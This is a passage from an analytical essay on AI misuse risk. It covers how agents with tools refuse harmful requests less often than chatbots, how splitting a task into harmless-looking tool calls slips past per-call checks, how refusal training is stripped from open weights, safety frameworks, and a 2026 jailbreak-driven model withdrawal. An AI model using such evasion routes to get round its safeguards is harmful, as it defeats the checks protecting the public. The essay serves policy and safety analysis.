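| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 looked almost identical in chat, but Qwen3 was more than twice as likely to go back on a refusal when it had tools. Command R looks the safest, but its low score partly reflects a general tendency to avoid tools, or difficulty using them, rather than good judgement about when to use them. It used tools for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama 3.1. It used them for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those uses was unsafe.

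Some of the gap may have other causes. The prompts for the tool versions named particular tools, so both the wording and the access to tools changed, and a model that refuses a request once may answer it the next time. But Gupta and colleagues also found that an internal signal associated with refusal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring the signal prevented some unsafe tool calls, mainly by stopping the model from using any tool.

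Training may have the same drawback. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that 33.6% of the harmful tool calls made by a set of open-weight models came with a genuine refusal in the same turn. In a small pilot, the researchers trained the models on written refusals to see whether they would also refuse to make harmful tool calls. Two of them stopped using the tool for harmless requests too.

These studies are strong evidence that a model's refusal rate in a chat test can't substitute for its refusal rate as an agent. They are weaker evidence about how often today's best agents would help with violence, because none of the studies tested violent requests and the two later ones used mostly small or old models. The studies of 27 models and of ten chatbots, which found that compliance with requests about attacks varied widely, tested only written replies, so the same models might do better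 or worse as agents.

### Harm in innocent parts

A harmful task can be hard to recognise when it is split into parts, just as a friend who is asked only to bring a cake or borrow a key can't tell that someone is planning a surprise party. Almost everyone who asks for any one part of a harmful task has an innocent purpose, so the risk would seldom justify denying them help, even if refusing the whole task would be an easy decision.

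Cartagena and Teixeira cite an experiment by Li and colleagues in which a series of tool calls, each harmless by itself, added up to a harmful result in more than 90% of attempts. A safeguard that examines one call at a time can therefore miss the harm almost completely. The researchers designed the sequences for that purpose, so the result doesn't measure how often people who want to cause harm would succeed. Similarly, in the US government's covert tests, nearly all of ChatGPT's answers passed OpenAI's review when taken one by one.

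An agent can recognise a harmful task better than a chatbot if it has the goal, the plan and notes on earlier steps, because these give far more evidence of what the user wants than a single question does. It loses that advantage if the scaffold splits the task and passes each part to a fresh copy of the model with no notes. Whether the model can recognise the harm then depends as much on how the scaffold shares information as on the model's training. A provider can partly make up for this by checking the whole sequence of actions, but not if the parts go to different companies.

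Splitting a task also requires knowing which parts it needs and how to put them back together. An organised group is more likely to have that knowledge than an angry teenager is.

### What the user no longer has to do

A written plan leaves its user with the obstacles that end many plots, such as a missing skill or fading resolve. If an agent carries out some of the steps, the user may no longer need that skill, or an accomplice who might reveal the plot. The user also faces fewer decisions about whether to continue.

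The evidence for that argument is thin. AISI noted that users need no particular technical skill to gain from a larger token budget, because they only have to pay for more tokens. But AISI's specialists built the set-up and chose the starting point. The tests measured what agents could do on the simulated network, and did not compare beginners who had an agent with beginners who had a chatbot or no AI. A beginner might fail to get the agent running or not notice that it had gone wrong.

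Tools and scaffolds could also work against the attacker. An agent that sends messages or buys things leaves records with several companies. A long task also gives the model more chances to refuse. If a model had a 5% chance of refusing at each of 32 steps, and the chances were independent, it would refuse at least once in about 81% of runs. The chances are probably not independent, because a model that has accepted the first few steps may well accept the rest. The user can also start again after a refusal.

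### Why hacking comes first

In a computer network, an agent's plan and its actions take the same form. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it, and the network returns a result within seconds. If the command fails, the agent can often read the error and try another. Reid and colleagues similarly explain that agents are strong in software because programs can check the results and mistakes show up quickly, which helps with both training and the task itself. In fields without quick checks, early errors can compound unnoticed.

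Attempts are also cheap. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run on the simulated network at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An agent that finishes one run in ten, as Kimi K3 did, would have about a 65% chance of finishing at least one of ten further runs. The odds would be lower against real defenders, since a failed attempt might alert them and lead them to close the gap. But agents did break into real companies' systems during security tests in 2026.

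Tools and scaffolds help an agent much less with physical violence than with work done entirely on a computer. The agent can search, compare and write, but somebody still has to get the materials and be in the right place. Feedback may arrive only when the attack fails, and a failed attempt often ends in arrest or injury, so the agent mostly can't rely on the retries that greatly raise its success rate on computer tasks. Devices that software can steer, such as drones, may narrow the difference, though a person still has to obtain and prepare them.

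For these reasons, an agent's progress on hacking tasks is a poor basis for predicting how much it would help with a bombing.

### The same model in a different scaffold

METR tests scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks and picks one before running the main test, so the horizon it reports applies to that combination of model and scaffold. AISI did not specially tune its set-up for the open-weight models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. Either result might change if somebody gave the model a better memory, ten times the budget or a tool the testers left out. The same model might achieve much less with fewer permissions.

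A model's dispositions carry over from one setup to another no better than its capabilities do. Changing only the standing instructions shifted one model's rate of safe behaviour by 57 points. A company that tests a chatbot and later lets it make purchases has created a different system, and the refusal results from the earlier test may no longer apply.

The company can repeat its tests before it adds the new tool, but the developer of an open-weight model can't test the scaffolds other people will build later. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps with the set-up used in July 2026, and anyone who has its weights can keep trying better set-ups.

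## Where to draw the line: ability, behaviour or expected harm

After training a model, a developer must decide whether to release it, to whom, and with what safeguards. A government may have to decide whether to step in. Both often have to decide before anyone knows who will use the model or what scaffolds people will build around it. They could judge the model only by what it can do, or they could also consider its safeguards or estimate how much harm it would add.

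### The argument from capability alone

Shevlane and colleagues' rule of thumb treats a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm in the wrong hands. The argument for it runs roughly as follows:

1. People can change a model's disposition or get round it.
2. A model with many users will have some who mean harm, and the provider can't reliably identify them.
3. The worst harms can't be undone.
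4. Therefore a model that is able to help cause them should count as dangerous, however it usually behaves.

The standard is also practical, because a developer can test a model's abilities before release, when there is no misuse to count. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes risk assessment as an attempt to understand how severe and how likely a harm would be. It notes that thresholds often rely on things testers can measure, such as results on model evaluations.

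Abilities can still be hard to measure. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective. In 2024 it had said that some of its tests left out basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities, such as choosing the best of several answers. Such tests can underestimate what a model can do, so a threshold that relies on them may trigger too late.

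The claim about dispositions is true, but it covers very different cases. A *jailbreak* is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) concedes that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any company at present. It also distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which get a model to do something specific, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. Safeguards that an expert can bypass can still stop most people. So the claim is a reason to give safeguards less weight, and they deserve less weight against a well-funded group than against a teenager.

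The claim about users is stronger, because even a very accurate detector mostly flags harmless users when people planning attacks are so rare. But a provider that can't find the attackers may still be able to identify some people it trusts. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to everyone in September and limited the less restricted Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. However, vetting shuts out many honest people and can't rule out a dishonest employee at a trusted partner.

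The scale of the harm and the developer's ability to correct a mistake matter more than irreversibility, because every death is irreversible, including one caused by a kitchen knife. Suppose a developer misjudges a model's capability, and the model contributes to one death a month. If the developer notices after three months and withdraws the model, three people die. If the weights are public and stay useful to attackers for five years, the same mistake leads to 60 deaths.

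### The chemistry teacher

The argument above must be missing something, because it also implies that chemistry teaching is dangerous, which few people would accept. A chemistry lecturer knows enough to help somebody make a poison. A student could lie about why they were asking, the lecturer can't be sure which students mean harm, and a poisoning can't be undone.

Its defenders can point to scale. If one person in 100,000 is planning violence, a lecturer who teaches 5,000 students over a career has about a one in twenty chance of teaching one. A chatbot with 100 million users would have about a thousand such users. A jailbreak can also work on every copy of a model, whereas a trick that works on one lecturer may fail on the next. Lecturers also see their students for months and may notice that something is wrong.

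Textbooks also reach millions of readers whom their authors never see. The defenders can answer that a textbook doesn't adapt its advice to the reader or help when something fails. This is a good answer, but like the others it concerns something besides the model's ability. Their argument depends on the number of users, what the provider can see and how much the model's help adds to what a book offers, so a sound standard has to include these factors.

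The argument therefore also requires that the model's help would add substantially to what people with harmful aims could do without it. That is plausible for a weapon that only a few specialists know how to make, but much less so for a shooting, which needs little planning and no rare knowledge.

A more modest version of the argument still holds if "dangerous" is taken as a label about handling, like the warning on a drum of acid. People can use the acid, but they have to store it carefully. A high score on a capability test would then mean that a model needs strong safeguards, but it wouldn't show whether the model's existing safeguards are good enough.

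### Counting safeguards and counterfactuals

One alternative is to judge *capability net of safeguards*, or what an attacker could get from the system despite refusals, filters, monitoring and limits on access. Testers can estimate it by giving people a fixed amount of time to try to extract harmful help. The estimate can become wrong as soon as someone discovers a better jailbreak. It also depends on the attacker, so a model that passes when tested with one kind of user can fail with another.

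Another alternative is *added expected harm*, which compares the world with the model to the world without it:

$$\text{added harm} = A_1 s_1 h_1 - A_0 s_0 h_0$$

Here $A$ is the number of attempted attacks in a year, $s$ is the share that succeed, and $h$ is the average harm of a success. The subscript 1 means with the model, and 0 means without it but with everything else people already have. This standard is the closest to what we care about, since it covers ability, safeguards, intent and every practical obstacle. It is also the hardest to apply, because nobody can observe what would happen without the model.

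The burden of proof is very important because attacks are too rare for statistics to show soon whether AI adds harm. A government that waits for proof of added harm would act far too late, while one that demands proof of no added harm would block almost everything. In practice someone has to act on estimates of harm, and the capability standard appeals partly because it doesn't require them.

### A hundred attempts a year

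Suppose people in some country attempt 100 attacks a year, and 2% succeed without AI. That gives two attacks. A new model raises the success rate to 4%, which gives four. Now suppose the model's safeguards block 90% of the help. If $b$ is the share of help blocked, the number of successful attacks is

$$A\,[s_0 + (1-b)(s_1 - s_0)] = 100 \times [0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.02] = 2.2$$

The model then adds one attack every five years instead of two a year. If the developer publishes the weights and everyone who attempts an attack uses a copy without safeguards, the number of attacks returns to four.

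The capability standard gives the same verdict in every case, because the model could always double the success rate. A standard that counts safeguards distinguishes a case with 2.2 expected attacks from one with four. To measure added expected harm, we must also compare these figures with the two attacks that would have happened without the model, and with whatever good the model does.

The number of attempts may change too, since a model might encourage people or make an attack look easier. If attempts rose by half, the result would be:

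| Version of the model | Success rate | Attacks from 100 attempts | Attacks from 150 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards block 90% of the help | 2.2% | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| No working safeguards | 4% | 4 | 6 |

The model with good safeguards would lead to as many attacks at about 182 attempts as the unprotected model does at 100. Safeguards that stop a model from giving technical help are therefore not enough if it also encourages people to attack. If a model instead talked a fifth of would-be attackers out of it, the remaining 80 attempts at 2.2% would give 1.76 attacks, fewer than without AI.

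The figure of 2.2 also assumes that the safeguards stop everyone equally well, which they probably don't. Suppose ten of the 100 people are skilled and succeed 11% of the time without AI, while the other 90 succeed 1% of the time. That still makes two attacks without AI and four with a model that doubles everyone's chances. If the safeguards keep all 90 beginners but none of the skilled people from getting the model's help, the total is 3.1, so blocking 90% of the people prevents less than half of the added attacks.

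### When the weights are public

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, refusal training is the main safeguard that remains in the copies. People can remove it, as they did with Llama 3.1 8B, and they share the modified models, so attackers don't each have to remove it themselves.

For an open-weight model, capability net of safeguards is therefore close to plain capability, and the argument from capability alone is at its strongest. But treating the two as equal assumes the worst case, in which every attacker uses a stripped copy. Some attackers would never think to look for one, and few people have the computers to run a very large model, though a company in a permissive country could offer access to a stripped one. If only a quarter of the people in the example used a stripped copy and the rest used the protected version, there would be 2.65 attacks a year instead of four.

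The example also shows why the most capable model may not add the most harm. Suppose a weaker open-weight model has no safeguards and raises the success rate only from 2% to 3%. It adds one attack a year, five times as many as the stronger closed model with safeguards that block 90% of its help.

Developers can test for the worst case before they release a model's weights. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It compared this version with open-weight models that people could already download, and concluded that even this version fell short of its threshold for high capability. This is the right kind of test for a release that nobody can reverse. The developer needs a wider margin than it would for a closed model, because people may later find better training methods and scaffolds.

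Open weights also have benefits. Hospitals and governments can run a model on their own computers without sending private data to a company, and researchers can study it directly. A standard based on added expected harm makes it possible to weigh these benefits against the extra attacks. If a model's abilities add little to violence, the benefits could easily outweigh the added harm even if its safeguards are worthless.

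### What triggers action

Companies and governments have written several standards. The main developer standards are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, whose third version dates from September 2025. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a second draft of its guidance on managing misuse risk in January 2025. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 appeared in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

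| Text | What triggers action | Where safeguards enter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Any of four thresholds of capability or use, such as significant help with chemical or biological weapons | The developer should argue that, with safeguards, catastrophe does not become significantly more likely |
| OpenAI | "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement | Before release at High, and during development at Critical |
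| Google DeepMind | A "critical capability level", where a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm | The company reviews a case for the model's safety before general release |
| EU code | Training on a very large scale, then tiers of risk based on capability | The developer must find the remaining risk acceptable before it proceeds |
| NIST draft | Foreseeable misuse, compared with what people could do without the model | The developer matches safeguards to the risk |
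| US executive order | A score on a classified test of hacking ability | Nowhere in the decision to designate a model |

The companies mostly use a model's capabilities to decide when to examine it more closely, and its safeguards to decide whether to go ahead. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as able to amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical capability as able to open new ones. An outside analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted in 2025 that the company had not yet said how it would respond to a Critical model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in hacking. OpenAI was therefore strengthening its monitoring and containment during training, before the model had any customers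 who could misuse it.

One of Anthropic's thresholds applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage. It therefore depends on a system's use and access as well as its capability, and evidence that a model lacks the propensity to deceive can count in its favour. The outline of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that the expected harm from their known misalignment is low, and that other measures would probably limit the damage from sabotage. If one of these claims is wrong, the others may still hold, unless they share the same mistake.

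The EU code draws the distinctions most clearly, listing capabilities, propensities and affordances as separate sources of risk. Affordances include the number of users, how the developer releases the model, and how easily someone could remove its guardrails, so two models with equal ability can pose different risks. But developers must define their risk tiers by capability and may also use propensities or risk estimates, so a company could comply while relying mainly on capability.

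The executive order comes closest to judging by capability alone. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability. Developers may then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and the order says that its section on new models authorises no mandatory licence. Such a crude trigger does little harm when it leads only to a closer look, but it would be much harder to defend if it led to a ban.

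All the company frameworks are also largely promises. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic committed to bringing its own risks down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. In the version in force since February 2026, it separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to carrying out the industry-wide measures alone. It argues that if a careful company pauses, careless ones may take the lead. That could be true, but every competitor can make the same argument for not pausing.

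### Added harm compared with what?

Any estimate of added harm needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine the result. Google DeepMind defines some of its levels by the extra expected harm from a model's help, and NIST, in its draft, asks developers to consider what people could do without the model. If people could do the same with a web search or an older model, the new model adds little harm.

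This seems reasonable for a single release, but each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose five models come out one after another, and each raises the success rate in the example by 0.4 percentage points, adding 0.4 attacks a year. A rule that restricted any model adding half an attack a year would allow all five, and the number of attacks would double from two to four a year. Similarly, if two companies publish equally capable models, each can truthfully say that its own adds nothing while the other is available.

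A fixed baseline avoids this. OpenAI's threshold for biology compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and for its threshold on new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. But as better tools spread, a comparison with a fixed date becomes less useful for judging what withholding one more model would achieve.

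Anthropic partly addresses the problem by requiring both figures. It promises to say when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If a comparison with those models plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must approve the report. These rules make it harder to rely on the comparison unnoticed, but they don't stop the total risk from rising.

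### Do the thresholds miss bombings and shootings?

OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the stability of global systems. The executive order measures only hacking. A chatbot could supply a workable plan to bomb a hotel, as one did in the US government's covert tests, without reaching any of these thresholds.

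California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI passed in 2025, would probably not cover a case in which a person used a chatbot's plan to kill 60 people with a conventional bomb. The law counts an incident as catastrophic if more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, but the model must also have contributed in one of a few listed ways, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or committing a crime without meaningful human oversight. The 60 deaths would meet the threshold, but the chatbot's written advice would probably not count as one of the listed contributions.

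Capability thresholds have good reason to leave out conventional attacks such as bombings and shootings. People planned these long before AI, and many models can describe one. A threshold low enough to cover them would include nearly every model, so it wouldn't help anyone decide which to restrict. OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if the harm would be, among other things, severe and "net new", which excludes most conventional attacks.

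Small attacks could still do a lot of harm in total. Twenty extra attacks a year that kill five people each would cause 100 deaths, the same as the expected deaths from a 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000. If an AI created both risks, a framework that considered only the large attack would ignore half of the expected deaths. Rare disasters may deserve more attention per expected death, because a society can learn from repeated small attacks and might not recover from a very large one. But the frameworks mostly ignore small attacks, and this reason only justifies giving them less weight.

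Developers do address ordinary violence elsewhere, through refusal training, usage policies and referrals to the police. Anthropic states in its policy that catastrophic risks are not its only concern. But developers are less accountable for how they handle ordinary violence. A company with a threshold for biological weapons has said publicly what it will do if it crosses that threshold, but there is no comparable public threshold for how many would-be gunmen its chatbot helps.

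For bombings and shootings, a threshold based on behaviour would probably work better than one based on ability. Most leading models have the relevant ability, so they differ mainly in whom they help and how much. A company could commit to a maximum rate at which its model gives usable help to a persistent tester in long conversations, and to a minimum standard for how the model handles users who seem to be preparing an attack. It would also need to limit how often the model refuses legitimate requests.

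### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government forced a leading model offline three days after its release. The dispute was about hacking and espionage, not physical violence, but it tested all of these standards because two products shared one underlying model.

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that on 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners for defensive work. It says researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

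On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals anywhere from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, but that it understood the government to be worried about a jailbreak. It objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases.

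In the government's letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead emphasised that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dawn. The report also quoted a person close to Anthropic as saying that the government had tested Fable 5 before release and approved it.

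Under the capability standard, the bypass was irrelevant. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had the same underlying ability from the start, so both were dangerous on 9 June and still dangerous when they returned. Neither Anthropic nor the government reasoned this way. Anthropic relied on its safeguards, and the government allowed the model's release and later its return.

If safeguards count when judging whether a model is dangerous, the bypass is relevant, and so is its severity. Anthropic uses *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers, and creates a safety margin by setting them to block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic says the Amazon technique got through only this margin and exposed none of the abilities that made Mythos special. That distinction is reasonable, though one successful bypass is also some evidence that others might get further.

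Anthropic's best argument was that the bypass added little harm because it gave an attacker almost nothing new. The company tested eight other models, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the comparison covers only what was in the Amazon report. It doesn't show how much a foreign intelligence service, with far more time and skill, could have extracted, which was the question in Lutnick's letter.

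The order did not fit that concern well either. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the rule Commerce cited covers military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, whereas the order applied to foreign nationals in general. The letter did not explain which military uses the models would make possible. The essay also questions whether letting someone use a model over the internet is an export, since the user never receives the model. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

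Mythos 5 returned first, although it had fewer safeguards. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, quotes Lutnick's finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners. The partners' identity presumably provided much of the protection. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the letter of 26 June named the approved organisations in an annex. It also reported that the shutdown had weakened the cyber defences of American allies. A standard based only on the model, or only on its filters, could not explain why the less protected version came back sooner.

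The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless programming requests. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as citing the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Anthropic had also promised to report security risks and work with officials on future releases, and Commerce kept the right to restore the controls if Anthropic failed to do so, according to Cyber Security News (2026). The filter, the promises and the government's estimate of the risk had changed, while the underlying capability had not been in dispute.

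Anthropic has since proposed that companies score jailbreaks by how far they take a user beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks they unlock, how much effort an attack would still require, and how easily others could find the technique. Such a score comes close to measuring added harm, and would have given both sides a more definite basis for their argument. But it leaves out who is likely to use the jailbreak, which was the government's stated concern.

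None of the repairs would have been possible if Anthropic had published the weights. No one could have switched the model off on the government's orders, and a new classifier would have protected only people who chose to install it.

The US government singled out Anthropic at first, but Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that it soon also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that whether people can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and how developers test them. On that view,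 a developer should hold back a capable model until its safeguards are ready, even if the model has never helped anyone do harm.
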